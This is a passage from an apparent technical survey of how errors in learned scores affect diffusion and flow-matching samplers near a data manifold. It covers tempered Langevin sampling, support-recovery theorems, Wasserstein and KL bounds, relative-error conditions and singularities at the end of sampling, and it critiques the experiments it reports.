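A network whose error is a fixed percentage of the score falls between the two limits. In the CIFAR-10 example, 0.1% of the score is 5.5. An error of this size moves samples by about 0.0006 if it points normal to the manifold, but changes the density by a factor of about 250 per unit length if it points along the manifold.

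Errors in the distance term can also affect the density indirectly. Suppose the learned score is the gradient of a log-density whose distance term is 0.1% too strong over one part of the manifold. The Gaussian there is then slightly too narrow in each normal direction, which lowers the probability of that part by 0.05% per direction. Over 3,052 normal directions, that part loses 78% of its probability relative to the rest of the manifold. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must recover the distance exactly before it can learn anything about the density. Their conclusion describes how the errors combine, not the order in which a network learns during training.

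Training also does little to correct small errors in the density. Noise along a manifold makes the position of the clean point uncertain, so even a perfect denoiser has a squared error of about σ² for each tangent direction. A score error e shifts the denoiser's output by σ²e and adds σ⁴e² to the loss. For data on a line with σ = 0.01, an error of 1 raises the loss by 0.01%, while an error of 100 doubles it. An error that noticeably skews the density would therefore be hard to distinguish from random variation between batches, although errors large enough to move samples off the line would be obvious in the loss.

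### Tempered-score sampling

Li and colleagues propose a sampler that gives up on the data density and aims for the uniform distribution on the manifold. It is a Langevin sampler that multiplies the learned score s by σ^α, for some α between 0 and 2, and leaves the noise unchanged:

x ← x + (ε/2) σ^α s(x) + √ε z.

With the exact score, it samples a density proportional to p_σ raised to the power σ^α. Apart from a constant, the log of this density is

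−dist(x)²/(2σ^(2−α)) + σ^α [log p(P(x)) + H(x)] + o(1).

As σ goes to zero, the first term still grows without bound away from the manifold, while the density and curvature terms vanish. The samples therefore spread evenly over the manifold's n-dimensional volume. Errors along the manifold shrink by the same factor. If the score error is o(σ^β) for some β > −2, any α with max(0, −β) < α < 2 gives the uniform distribution in the limit.

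At any given σ, the sampler evens out the density but makes off-manifold errors larger, as the line example shows. With α = 1 and σ = 0.01, an error of 1 along the line changes the density by 1% per unit length instead of a factor of 2.7. The pull toward the line is also weaker, so the spread of the samples around it grows from 0.01 to 0.1. An error of 100 still changes the density by a factor of 2.7 per unit length. Raising α to 1.5 reduces this factor to 1.1 but increases the spread to 0.32.

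The formula for the limiting density requires s to be a gradient, which a neural network's output generally is not. When s is not a gradient, the limiting density of a Langevin sampler has no known general formula. Li and colleagues assume that it has the form c(x) exp(−V(x)/σ^(2−α)), up to corrections that vanish with σ. They substitute this form into the equation that a steady density must satisfy and match terms of the same order in σ. The largest terms require V to be half the squared distance to the manifold, the next require c to be constant along normal directions, and the ones after that require c to be constant along the manifold. The proof also assumes that the limiting distribution is unique.

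Tempering can also make sampling faster. In an example by Li and colleagues, the score error gives the log-density on the unit circle two peaks, at the leftmost and rightmost points. If the error grows as 1/σ, the dip between the peaks is 100 nats deep at σ = 0.01, and an ordinary Langevin sampler needs an exponentially long time to cross it. With α = 1.5, the dip is 0.1 nats deep.

A uniform distribution on a manifold is useful for studying the manifold's shape or exploring designs that are rare in the data. It does not reproduce the frequencies in the data, so using it for ordinary generation replaces one error in how samples are distributed along the manifold with another.

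### Tests on a circle and an ellipse

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from a circle of radius 1 and an ellipse with half-axes 1 and 2. Most of the data were on one side, with a density proportional to exp(cos θ) up to rotation, where θ is the angle that parameterises the curve. They ran ordinary and tempered Langevin sampling at σ = 0.01, with α = 1 for the tempered sampling. The density of the ordinary samples clearly differed from that of the data, while the tempered samples were close to uniform in arc length.

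The settings listed in the paper do not support its description of the ordinary sampler as running until convergence. That sampler took 10,000 steps of size 0.1, with random motion of variance 2σ² per unit time. Over the whole run, a sample moves about 0.45 along the curve, while the circle's circumference is 6.3. The tempered sampler adds more noise relative to its drift and moves samples ten times as far. The ordinary sampler's wrong density may therefore come as much from where the samples started as from errors in the learned score.

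In a second test, Li and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown score errors by adding a fixed error field to the exact score. The data were concentrated around the leftmost point of the circle, with density proportional to exp(−4 cos θ). The error was the negative gradient of ½‖x − a‖⁴, where a is the rightmost point. It is of order 1, meaning that it does not depend on σ, but its length reaches 16 at the leftmost point. Adding −½‖x − a‖⁴ to the data's log-density cancels the terms in cos θ, so an ordinary Langevin sampler would converge to a density proportional to exp(−2 cos² θ), which has peaks at the top and bottom of the circle and none where the data are concentrated. Li and colleagues ran a standard reverse diffusion with this score, and its samples deviated strongly from the data, while tempered sampling again gave a nearly uniform distribution.

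### Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5

In the largest experiment, Li and colleagues applied tempering to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model from 2022. They added corrector steps to its usual sampler and multiplied the score by σ^α in those steps. They left the guidance term, which steers images toward the prompt, unchanged. They evaluated the images with CLIP, a network that maps images and text to comparable lists of features. They measured the average similarity between the images and their prompt, where higher is better, and between images for the same prompt, where lower means more diverse.

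The table gives results for three prompts, which ask for creative furniture, an innovative car design and creative architecture. The tuned columns show the best scores over different numbers of corrector steps and, for the tempered version, different values of α. The last two columns show averages over 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 corrector steps with α fixed at 1, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Prompt and score | No corrector | Ordinary corrector, tuned | Tempered corrector, tuned | Ordinary corrector, average | Tempered corrector, average |
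|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, match to prompt | 29.56 | 29.40 | 30.20 | 29.13 | 29.55 |
| Furniture, similarity between images | 80.78 | 81.24 | 80.76 | 81.65 | 81.28 |
| Car, match to prompt | 26.23 | 26.30 | 26.62 | 26.23 | 26.28 |
| Car, similarity between images | 87.30 | 87.20 | 87.14 | 87.75 | 87.68 |
| Architecture, match to prompt | 27.36 | 27.13 | 27.32 | 26.93 | 27.11 |
| Architecture, similarity between images | 81.53 | 81.03 | 80.76 | 81.58 | 81.28 |

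The tuned columns overstate how well both correctors perform, because they take the best value of each score separately. For furniture, the ordinary corrector's 29.40 came from 5 steps and its 81.24 from 10. The tempered corrector was also tuned over more settings.

The comparison at equal numbers of steps is fairer. With α = 1, tempering improved the match to the prompt in all 15 cases and diversity in 14, but the average gains are only 0.21 and 0.25 points, and the paper gives no measure of random variation. Tempering also does not clearly improve on using no corrector. With α = 1, it gave more diverse images than the plain sampler in only 3 of the 15 cases. For furniture and architecture, the ordinary corrector worsened the match to the prompt, and tempering recovered some of the loss.

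Even a large gain would show little about the manifold, since neither evaluation score measures how far the samples are from it or how evenly they cover it. A simpler explanation for the better match to the prompt is that tempering shrinks the main part of the score but not the guidance term, so guidance has relatively more influence.

### The theorem's assumptions

The quantity E in the theorem measures the score of the final distribution of samples, not the error of a trained network. The two are the same for a Langevin sampler that has converged, if the network's output is a gradient. For the reverse SDE or the probability-flow ODE, the final distribution also depends on errors at all earlier noise levels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not follow these errors along the sampling path. The theorem does not apply to a sampler whose outputs lie exactly on the manifold, because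 its distribution has no density in the surrounding space.

The expansion also assumes the true data density. Chen and Slepčev (2026) note in *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* that, with a finite training set, an accurate score at very low noise points toward individual training examples. The theorem does not give the number of examples a model needs for either level of accuracy, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the separation as a non-statistical result in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*.

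Real data also have some thickness around the manifold. If sensor noise of size τ blurs the data in the normal directions, the normal score becomes −y/(σ² + τ²). The normal score stops growing once σ falls below τ, and so does the advantage of the support over the density.

The strongest assumption is that E bounds the error everywhere in a tube of fixed width. Training constrains the score mainly where noised data are common, which is a band much thinner than the tube when σ is small. With one normal direction and σ = 0.01, a noised point lies more than 0.1 from the manifold with probability about 10⁻²³.

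Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Robustness of Langevin Dynamics to Score Function Error* that Langevin sampling can end far from the target after any polynomial number of steps, even for simple high-dimensional distributions and an arbitrarily small average score error. Diffusion samplers, however, do have guarantees based on the average error.

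## How noisy sampling responds to errors in the score

The reverse SDE lowers the noise at every step, so it never reaches the distribution that a faulty score would give at a fixed noise level. An early error can fade before sampling ends, or it can add to later ones. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the error points along the manifold or away from it.

### How an error reaches the final sample

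Suppose the data lie evenly along a very long line in the plane, and the learned score equals the exact score plus a constant error e. A step from σ to σ′ moves the sample by σ² − σ′² times the score and adds noise of variance σ² − σ′². Along the line the exact score is zero, so nothing opposes the error, and over the whole run it moves the sample by eσ₀², where σ₀ is the noise level at the start. In the normal direction, the exact score −y/σ² pulls the sample back at every step. With small steps, the average height above the line is

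y = (σ²/σ₀²) y₀ + eσ² ln(σ₀²/σ²).

An error of 1 acting from σ₀ = 1 down to σ = 0.002 therefore moves a sample by 1 along the line but by only 0.00005 off it. Any initial height y₀ shrinks with the square of the noise level.

The error may also grow as the noise falls. An error of 1/σ that acts from σ₀ = 0.1 onward moves a sample at most 0.2 along the line, and its effect in the normal direction vanishes with σ. If a Langevin sampler runs to convergence under such an error, its samples all collapse to one point, but the reverse SDE doesn't spend long enough at low noise for this to happen. An error of c/σ² in the normal direction leaves the sample at distance c from the line, however far the noise falls. So, as in the analysis at a fixed noise level, errors must grow more slowly than σ⁻² for the samples to reach the line.

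These calculations assume that the error points in the same direction at every step. An independent random error at each step largely averages out, because it adds variance of order (σ² − σ′²)², which is small compared with the sampler's own noise. *Assessing the Quality of Denoising Diffusion Models in Wasserstein Distance* (2025) tested this by adding standard Gaussian noise to the score at every step of a 1,000-step sampler. On CIFAR-10, FID improved with the number of steps at about the same rate as with the clean score, but higher-resolution images deteriorated more. A real network's errors are more harmful because the network makes the same error whenever it sees the same input.

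Karras and colleagues found signs that errors accumulate when sampling repeatedly adds noise to an image and removes it. Too many rounds of this gradually erased detail with every dataset and network they tried, and colours drifted toward oversaturation at very low and very high noise levels. Neither problem appeared with denoisers computed exactly, so the learned denoisers were probably the cause. They suspected that networks remove slightly too much noise, and partly compensated by adding slightly more than the theory prescribes.

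### Why the supports can coincide exactly

In *Score-Based Generative Models Detect Manifolds*, Pidstrigach (2022) proves that a sampler can have a faulty score and still produce exactly the right support. The argument compares the paths that samples take under the faulty and the exact score. In a single step, the sampler draws the next point from a Gaussian. An error e in the score shifts the centre of this Gaussian, but both the shifted and the unshifted Gaussian cover the whole space. So the error changes how likely each move is, not which moves are possible. If the step adds noise √Δ z, the ratio of the two probabilities is

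exp(√Δ e·z − ½Δ‖e‖²).

Multiplying these ratios over all steps gives a weight for the whole path. Girsanov's theorem gives the continuous-time version. As long as the weights remain well behaved down to zero noise, the faulty sampler takes the same paths as the exact one, with different probabilities. The exact sampler's paths end on the manifold with probability one, so the faulty sampler's paths do too, because reweighting cannot make a zero-probability event possible.

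A sufficient condition for this, due to Novikov, is that the average of

exp(½ ∫ ‖e‖² dσ²)

over the sampler's paths is finite. Any bounded error meets it, and so does an error bounded by a constant times σ⁻ᵃ with a < 1. At a = 1 the integral diverges, though only logarithmically. When the condition holds, the sample distribution and the data distribution give zero probability to exactly the same sets. This is stronger than having the same support, since it also rules out a sampler that puts positive probability on a single point of a smooth curve.

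A wrong starting distribution is harmless in the same sense. Pidstrigach shows that if the score is exact, the KL divergence between samples and data is no larger than the divergence between the starting distribution and the fully noised data. Pidstrigach also bounds this starting divergence for a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance. For CIFAR-10-sized images with a variance of 0.25 per pixel value, it is at most 0.06 nats when sampling starts at σ = 80.

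### Tests with deliberately wrong scores

In the first of four tests that Pidstrigach uses to illustrate the theorems, the data come from two narrow Gaussians on a line, centred at −2 and 2, with weights of one third and two thirds. The sampler starts from the wrong distribution and has a constant error in its score, given as 3 in the figure caption but 1 in the appendix. The samples fall in the same two regions as the data but with the wrong distribution. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the data and sample distributions both have the whole line as their support. The test therefore shows that the samples concentrate in the right places, not that the sampler recovers a support.

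The second test uses the unit circle, a score error of length 1 pointing down, and a starting distribution centred 1.5 units to the right. The samples ended on the circle, mostly in its lower right part. According to the appendix, however, the data were 256 evenly spaced points, with gaps of 0.025 between them. The final steps reach a noise level of about 0.003, low enough for the samples to settle on individual points, but the plot hides this because it smooths the samples by about the width of a gap. The third test repeats the second with nine points, and the samples visibly landed on them, in unequal numbers.

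For the fourth test, Pidstrigach computed the exact score of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images after noising and added an error of 1 to every component, which makes an error vector of length 55. The sampler produced near-copies of training images, at a distance of around 0.07 from the closest one, or 0.0013 per pixel value. Nearly all of them were mostly white, and with an error of −1 they were mostly black. In principle every training image still has positive probability, but the probability of a typical one is tiny, so a model can have the same support as the data and still cover it very poorly.

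A network can also show this combination without any deliberate error. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial score matching and improved sampling for image generation*, trained a score network on images that overlay three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible digit combinations. All 1,000 appeared among 26,000 samples, but their frequencies had a KL divergence of 1.36 from the correct ones. Random variation alone would give about 0.02, and the best generative adversarial network (GAN) in the comparison reached 0.06. A digit classifier identified the combinations, and it labels even malformed digits, so the test does not show how close the samples were to the manifold.

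### The same theorem predicts memorisation

Pidstrigach's theorem also applies to a finite training set, as the last two of these tests show, because it does not require the support to be a smooth manifold. If a network's score stays within a bounded distance of the training set's exact score, the sampler can only produce training examples. The network's training loss penalises distance from that exact score. Pidstrigach concludes that a model can generalise only if its error relative to the training-set score is unbounded.

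Measurements on a CIFAR-10 model that Song and colleagues had trained were consistent with this. The network's score was close to the training-set score at high noise, but the gap grew very large as the noise approached zero, and so did the estimated average in Novikov's condition. Sampling paths that used the training-set score ended on a training image, while those that used the network's score ended some distance away.

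A divergent average does not prove that a model generalises, because Novikov's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The estimate of the average is also hard to trust, because most path weights are tiny and a few are extremely large. A model whose samples miss the manifold could also have an unbounded gap from the training-set score. The theorem does show that no network can satisfy its condition for both the training set and a continuous distribution on the manifold. The network's architecture and training determine which of the two it stays closer to.

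### Bounds on the distance between distributions

Pidstrigach's theorems assume continuous time and sampling down to zero noise. De Bortoli (2022), in *Convergence of denoising diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, allows finite steps and early stopping, and bounds the Wasserstein distance W₁ between samples and data. The only assumption about the data is that they lie in a bounded, closed set, which could be a manifold or a training set. The score error at every point x must be at most M(1 + ‖x‖)/σ². With a constant noising rate, the bound has the form

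W₁ ≤ C [ e^(2L²/σ²) (M + √h)/σ⁴ + e^(2L²/σ²) e^(−T) + σ ],

where σ is the noise level at which sampling stops, L is the diameter of the set, h limits the step size, T is the length of the noising process, and C depends on d and L. The three terms cover score and step errors, the starting error, and the noise that remains at the end.

The bound proves convergence, because it goes to zero if M, h and 1/T shrink fast enough before σ does, but it gives no useful number for a real model. With L = 1 and σ = 0.04, the exponential factor is about 10⁵⁴³, and the score error and step size would have to be small enough to offset it.

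The exponential factor comes from a worst-case estimate of how fast two nearby paths can separate. If the data consist of just two points, −1 and 1, the slope of the score halfway between them is 1/σ⁴ − 1/σ², so at low noise a small difference in position grows rapidly. Close to either point, the slope is about −1/σ² and differences shrink. The proof uses the worst slope along the whole path, although a sample is unlikely to be near the midpoint at low noise. De Bortoli shows that a tighter limit on the slope, proportional to 1/σ², replaces the exponential with a power of 1/σ. But a smooth manifold can meet this condition only if it is convex, which excludes even a circle.

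When the model learns from N examples, De Bortoli adds a term of roughly N^(−1/n) to the bound to account for the difference between the training set and the true distribution. With n = 20, halving this term takes about a million times as many examples. A model that only reproduced its training examples would also satisfy the bound.

A bound on W₁ also limits off-manifold error, because the average distance from a sample to the manifold cannot exceed W₁. If W₁ is 0.01, for example, at most 10% of the samples can lie more than 0.1 from the manifold.

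De Bortoli's main theorem requires control of the score error at every point, which training does not provide. Denoising score matching minimises the error at points that the true noising process visits, according to *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025). De Bortoli also has a version that uses an average error, but the average is over points that the faulty sampler visits. The later *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (2024) proves a W₁ bound using the average that training measures, which is the squared score error weighted by σ², and a condition that makes very large network outputs rare.

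The Girsanov argument gives a simple bound of this kind. Apart from the starting error, the KL divergence from the noised data at the final noise level to the samples is at most half the integral of the average squared error over σ². If the error is a fraction δ of the score, this is at most

δ²d ln(σ₀/σ).

For d = 3,072, σ₀ = 80 and σ = 0.002, a relative error of 0.1% gives 0.03 nats, so at most 13% of the probability is in the wrong place. A relative error of 1% gives 3.3 nats, which guarantees almost nothing. This standard is demanding because it gives errors normal to the manifold, which the sampler would mostly correct, the same weight as errors along it.

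### Support recovery with large relative errors

Alieva and colleagues prove much more tolerant results by giving up on the distribution and asking only whether samples approach the manifold. They assume that the learned score ŝ satisfies

‖ŝ(x) − s(x)‖ ≤ δ‖s(x)‖

at every point x and every noise level, where s is the exact score. The manifold must be smooth, bounded and without edges, and the data density on it must be bounded above and away from zero. For the usual reverse SDE in continuous time, any δ below 50% is enough for samples to converge to the manifold with probability one from any starting point.

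The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity tracked to prove stability. Here it is V = 1/p_σ(x)^β, evaluated along a sample's path, where β is a small positive number. V is large where noised data are rare. The score pulls the sample toward higher density, which lowers V, while the random noise tends to raise it. With the exact score, the pull exceeds the effect of the noise by a margin proportional to (1 − β)‖s‖². A relative error of δ can reduce this margin by at most 2δ‖s‖² on the same scale. So V does not increase on average if 2δ ≤ 1 − β, and a suitable β exists whenever δ is below 50%. Since V is also never negative, it converges to a finite limit. At any point off the manifold, p_σ goes to zero as the noise vanishes and V goes to infinity, so the path has to approach the manifold.

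Alieva and colleagues also bound how quickly the samples approach. In terms of σ, the distance eventually stays below a limit that behaves like

σ √((d − n) ln(2/σ²)).

For CIFAR-10-sized images with n = 20, this expression equals 0.40 at σ = 0.002. It describes the limit of small σ, so it is not a guarantee at that noise level. The noise alone would produce a distance of σ√(d − n) = 0.11.

Sampling can still succeed when the error in the score exceeds the 50% threshold. Suppose the manifold is flat and the learned score points in the right direction but is too weak by a fraction δ. When δ is below 50%, the spread of the samples in each normal direction shrinks in proportion to σ. Above 50%, it shrinks like σ^(2(1 − δ)). This is slower than the proved rate, but the spread still goes to zero for any δ below 100%.

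Their second theorem allows steps of finite size and any relative error in the score below 100%. It assumes that each step multiplies the noise variance by the same ratio α, so the noise level never reaches zero. The exact sampler moves the sample a fraction 1 − α of the way to the denoiser's output. If the relative error is below 100%, the estimated output is closer to the exact output than the sample is, so the step still brings the sample nearer to it. The number of steps needed then grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The limit cannot be higher, because a network that always outputs zero has a relative error of exactly 100%, and its samples move at random.

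A sampler can also add more noise than usual and strengthen the pull to match. In continuous time, doubling the multiplier γ on the score from 2 to 4 raises the allowed relative error to 75%. But the stronger pull can overshoot when the steps are large. At γ = 4, the result for finite steps allows any error below 100% only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.4, the limit falls to 67%.

### A worked case with a step ratio of 0.9

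If α = 0.9, the exact pull near a flat part of the manifold would multiply the distance to it by 0.9 at each step. An error of 50% (δ = 0.5) can cancel half of that movement, raising the factor to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If nothing else affected the distance, 135 steps at this factor would reduce it a thousandfold.

The theorem guarantees a slower rate, at which the average distance is multiplied at each step by a factor that can be arbitrarily close to 0.9^(1/6), or about 0.983. At that rate, the same reduction takes about 390 steps. The fresh noise accounts for little of the difference, since its size is multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.949, at each step. Most of the difference comes from the medial axis, where the denoiser's output can be far from the manifold.

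To control this, Alieva and colleagues have to choose the width, σ^(2c), of a strip around the medial axis. They show that outside the strip the denoiser is within about σ^(2b) of the projection if 2b + c < 1, so the strip can't be too narrow. The noise in one step has size proportional to σ, so it leaves a sample inside the strip with probability of about σ^(2c − 1). For this to be no larger than σ^(2b), c must exceed b + ½, which limits how wide the strip can be. Both conditions can hold only if b is below 1/6. Bounding the probability of landing in the strip was the hardest part of the work, because the medial axis of a smooth manifold can be extremely irregular. They developed the proof of this bound with help from ChatGPT.

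For a single path, the guaranteed factor is better, close to 0.9^(1/4), or 0.974, but the bound is multiplied by an unknown random constant. The bound on the average also has an unspecified constant that depends on the manifold. So the theorem can't be used to calculate how many steps a particular image model needs.

Alieva and colleagues illustrate the slowdown with a network trained on a two-dimensional example. Samples that started near the medial axis took more steps to come within 0.05 of the manifold. Distance explains part of this, since points on the medial axis are farther from the manifold than their neighbours. With an exact pull toward the manifold and their step ratio of 0.95, a sample takes 59 steps to get that close from a distance of 1 and 45 steps from 0.5. Their second experiment, which ran 200 simulations from each starting point, is better evidence for an effect of the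 axis itself. The final positions varied most for starting points along the medial axis, where a little noise determines which part of the manifold attracts the sample.

### What a relative error bound requires

Even a tolerance of 50% or 100% is strict, because the bound must hold at every point. Where the exact score is zero, the learned score must also be zero, so even an error of 0.001 breaks the assumption. Such points exist at every noise level, for example at each peak of the noised density.

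The condition is also strict near the manifold. In the earlier example of a circle with density proportional to exp(cos θ), the score on a curve just inside the circle is purely tangential, with length at most about 1. A 50% relative error there is an absolute error of at most about 0.5, so the network must learn roughly how the density changes around the circle. One noise width away, at σ = 0.01, the score has length 100, and the same percentage allows an error of 50.

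This condition is probably stricter than the proof needs. Adding a constant error of size K to the relative error shifts the estimated denoiser output by at most σ²K. This shift shrinks faster than the errors the finite-step argument already allows, so the argument would still work. In the line example, too, a constant error had almost no effect in the normal direction.

The requirement is harder to dismiss far from the data, where training gives little information and so nothing keeps a network's relative error below 100%. Alieva and colleagues argue that the score need not be accurate where it is huge, because samples eventually keep away from such regions. But their proof of this assumes that the error bound holds everywhere, including in those regions. If a network's score points the wrong way in some region, a sample that enters it could stay off the manifold.

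### Stopping early and the last denoising step

The theorems that guarantee exact recovery of the support assume the noise goes to zero. Practical samplers stop earlier, partly because the exact score grows without limit as the noise shrinks. In the sampler of Karras and colleagues, the lowest nonzero noise level is 0.002. At that level, even a perfect CIFAR-10-sized sample is about 0.11 from the manifold. De Bortoli notes that samples and data do not have the same support in practice.

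The noise level at which sampling can stop depends on the manifold. *Linear Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) recommends stopping only once the remaining noise is smaller than the scale on which the manifold looks flat, because more noise would blur the manifold's shape.

The usual remedy is a last step that returns the denoiser's output and adds no noise. Karras and colleagues do this with an Euler step from noise level 0.002 to zero. With an exact denoiser, the only remaining off-manifold error is a small inward shift caused by curvature, which is 0.00004 for n = 20 and a mean curvature of 1.

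A faulty score also weakens the remedy. In the worked case on a flat manifold, suppose the learned score is only half as strong as it should be. After 201 steps from σ = 80 to 0.002, the samples are about 0.62 from the manifold, compared with 0.12 for the exact score with the same steps. The last denoising step only halves the distance, to 0.31. The theorem covers this case because the distance would go to zero with further steps, but the sampler stops at σ = 0.002.

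Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured the effect of the last step using trained networks whose final noise level was 0.01. They compared an ordinary annealed Langevin sampler, which leaves more noise than intended, with a version that keeps the noise on schedule and adds none at the end. The table shows FID with one step per noise level.

| Network | Dataset | Sampler | Without last denoising | With last denoising |
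|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ermon's | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 36.3 | 13.3 |
| Song and Ermon's | CIFAR-10 | on schedule | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Ho and colleagues' | CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 25.3 | 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues' | CIFAR-10 | on schedule | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Song and Ermon's | Churches | ordinary | 43.2 | 40.3 |
| Song and Ermon's | Churches | on schedule | 41.5 | 40.7 |

The FID gains on CIFAR-10 with the ordinary sampler are large, although the change in the images is not visible to the eye. They helped explain why a new version of Song and Ermon's method had made better-looking images without improving FID. The results also mean that an FID gap between two samplers may come from invisible leftover noise, so *Score-Based Generative Modeling with Critically-Damped Langevin Diffusion* (2021) applied the same last step to nearly all the models it compared.

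Better denoising at the end of sampling cannot correct all earlier errors. *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching* (2025) stopped some weaker flow-matching models at t = 0.95, which corresponds to σ = 0.05, and finished the images with a separately trained denoiser. FID improved slightly, but the models still did worse than the standard model, so most of their disadvantage must have arisen before t = 0.95.

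It is doubtful that real networks meet even the 100% limit at the lowest noise levels. Karras and colleagues scale their loss so that a network gets a loss of about 1 if it leaves a slightly noisy image unchanged, which amounts to a score of zero. They found that training barely lowered the loss at very low noise, so the network removed little of the noise there. If images lay on a thin manifold, an exact denoiser would remove almost all of it, and the network's relative error would be close to 100%. Alternatively, images may have some thickness of their own, from sensor noise for example, which no denoiser can tell from the added noise. The relative error could then be small, but the exact score would not keep growing as the theorems assume. Karras and colleagues call noise at this level irrelevant, which is true for the appearance of an image, since 0.002 is about a quarter of the step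 between neighbouring 8-bit pixel values.

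## How noise-free sampling and flow matching respond to errors

The probability-flow ODE and flow matching add no noise after the starting point, so each starting point has a single path, and an error in the learned field moves the sample to a different point. The sample then stays near the manifold only if the learned field directs it back. When sampling does add noise along the way, a bounded score error changes only the probability of each move, so the support can remain exactly the same.

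### Errors on a flat manifold

Suppose the data lie on the line y = 0 in the plane and a model learns them by straight-line flow matching. A sample that starts at height y₀ follows y(t) = y₀(1 − t), so the exact vertical velocity at height y is −y/(1 − t). This holds for any distribution of starting noise and any pairing of noise with data, because the height of every training path shrinks by the same factor, 1 − t. The distance from any flat manifold shrinks in the same way.

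A constant error e in the vertical velocity changes the path to

y(t) = (1 − t)(y₀ − e·log(1 − t)).

The error's contribution peaks at 0.37e, then falls to 0.046e by t = 0.99 and to zero at t = 1, because the pull toward the line strengthens without limit. No such pull acts along the line. The same error in that direction moves the sample by e if the exact velocity along the line does not depend on position, and by 1.25e if the data follow a standard Gaussian along the line and training pairs them independently with Gaussian noise.

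A vertical error of c/(1 − t) leaves the sample at height c, so the error must grow more slowly than 1/(1 − t) for samples to reach the line. Equivalently, the denoiser's error in the normal direction must go to zero, which is the same condition as the σ⁻² limit on the score error.

The same score error affects the reverse SDE and the probability-flow ODE differently. In the earlier line example, a constant score error of 1 moved the SDE's samples by 1 along the line and 0.00005 off it. The same error moves the ODE's samples by 0.5 along the line and 0.002 off it. The ODE's error off the line is about 40 times larger because its pull toward the line is half as strong. A final denoising step removes this difference, leaving both samplers' outputs 0.000004 from the line.

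A result by Wan and colleagues extends the flat example to curved sets. Suppose the denoiser's output misses the sample's projection by at most a fraction ζ of the sample's distance from the manifold, with ζ below 1. If the path also avoids the medial axis, the distance shrinks at least as fast as σ^(1 − ζ). With ζ = 0.5, lowering σ from 1 to 0.002 reduces the distance to at most 4.5% of its initial value. They state the result for the exact denoiser, but the proof uses only the fact that the sample moves toward the denoiser's output, so it also covers a learned one.

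### The effect of a limited slope

A network that outputs the velocity directly cannot match a slope of −1/(1 − t) all the way to t = 1, because a smooth function with bounded weights has a bounded slope. Suppose the network's slope cannot go below −100. A sample that starts at distance 1 from the line follows the exact path until t = 0.99, when its distance is 0.01. The slope then stays at −100, which shrinks the distance by a factor of 2.7 by t = 1, so the sample ends about 0.004 from the line. If the slope's magnitude is limited to L, the final distance is 0.37/L.

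On a flat manifold with the dimensions used for CIFAR-10, a sample would start as noise about 55 from the manifold and end about 0.2 away. With pixel values from −1 to 1, that remaining distance is roughly half an 8-bit step per value, which is too small to see. With L = 10, it would be about five steps per value, enough to look like grain.

Because of the limit, part of the learning error also remains in the samples. A constant velocity error of 1 has no effect in the normal direction when the slope is exact, but it leaves samples 0.023 off the line for L = 100 and 0.15 off it for L = 10.

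A network that outputs the denoiser avoids this limit. The exact denoiser's vertical output is zero at every height, which is easy to learn, and the sampler does the division by 1 − t. Wan and colleagues add that training the denoiser can be more stable, since it stays bounded at any fixed point while the velocity may not. However, a denoiser error that persists to the end of sampling passes directly into the sample.

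### Unbounded velocity at the end time

Wan and colleagues prove that whenever the data do not fill the space, the exact velocity at any fixed point off both the support and its medial axis goes to infinity as t approaches 1. If the data do fill the space and have a sufficiently smooth density, the velocity stays bounded. Samples can still move at finite speed when the velocity at fixed points goes to infinity. In the flat example, a sample's height shrinks in proportion to the remaining time, so its velocity stays at −y₀.

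Cont (2026), in *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models*, examines the same singularity for data spread uniformly over a sphere that lies in a flat subspace. Let z be a sample's displacement out of this subspace. The probability-flow ODE gives dz/dσ = z/σ, so z is proportional to σ along every path. Every path therefore reaches z = 0 when the sampler runs toward the data, and no path running from the data toward noise can start at σ = 0 with z ≠ 0. The exact ODE generates samples without trouble, but it is not a regular, invertible map of the surrounding space at zero noise.

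Stopping at a positive noise level restores invertibility, but the inverse magnifies errors normal to the manifold. For a flat manifold, Cont calculates that the sampler shrinks each normal direction tenfold between σ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so running it backwards, for instance to find the noise that produces a given image, magnifies normal errors tenfold. With eight normal directions, volumes shrink by a factor of 10⁸, which is one reason diffusion models' likelihoods are unstable. Cont recommends stopping early and treating the last stretch separately, for example with a denoising step.

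In a numerical test, Cont solved the equation for z with an adaptive method, which needed 98 evaluations of the velocity to reach σ ≈ 0.32 and 470 to reach σ ≈ 0.003. It needed this many because Cont used the noise variance as time, and the path is curved in that variable. As a function of σ, the path is a straight line, which one Euler step follows exactly. The loss of invertibility is the same in either variable.

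### The discontinuity at the medial axis

The denoiser has a second singularity, which no change of variable removes. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the data are at −1 and 1 with equal weights, and the exact denoiser is tanh(x/σ²). As σ shrinks, this approaches a jump from −1 to 1 at the midpoint, where its slope is 1/σ². Standard existence theorems for differential equations require this slope to be bounded, so they cannot be used to show that paths converge. Wan and colleagues instead show that paths enter a thin neighbourhood of the data, away from the medial axis, and stay there. For data on a manifold, the distance a sample still has to move at noise level σ is at most of order √σ. They conjecture that the order is σ, as in the flat example.

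The jump mainly causes errors along the manifold. For uniform data on a unit circle, the exact flow never changes a sample's angle, so two samples 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the centre end up 2 apart, both still on the circle. A small learning error near the medial axis can similarly send a sample to a different part of the manifold without preventing it from getting there.

### Lyapunov exponents

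A Lyapunov exponent is the long-run exponential rate at which a small displacement of a sample grows or shrinks. In *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate these exponents for a variant of flow matching that pairs noise with data by optimal transport, which minimizes the average squared distance between paired points.

Under this pairing, at any time between 0 and 1, each point on a training path belongs to one pair only, so the denoiser returns a single data point rather than an average. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that this data point is the value of u that minimises

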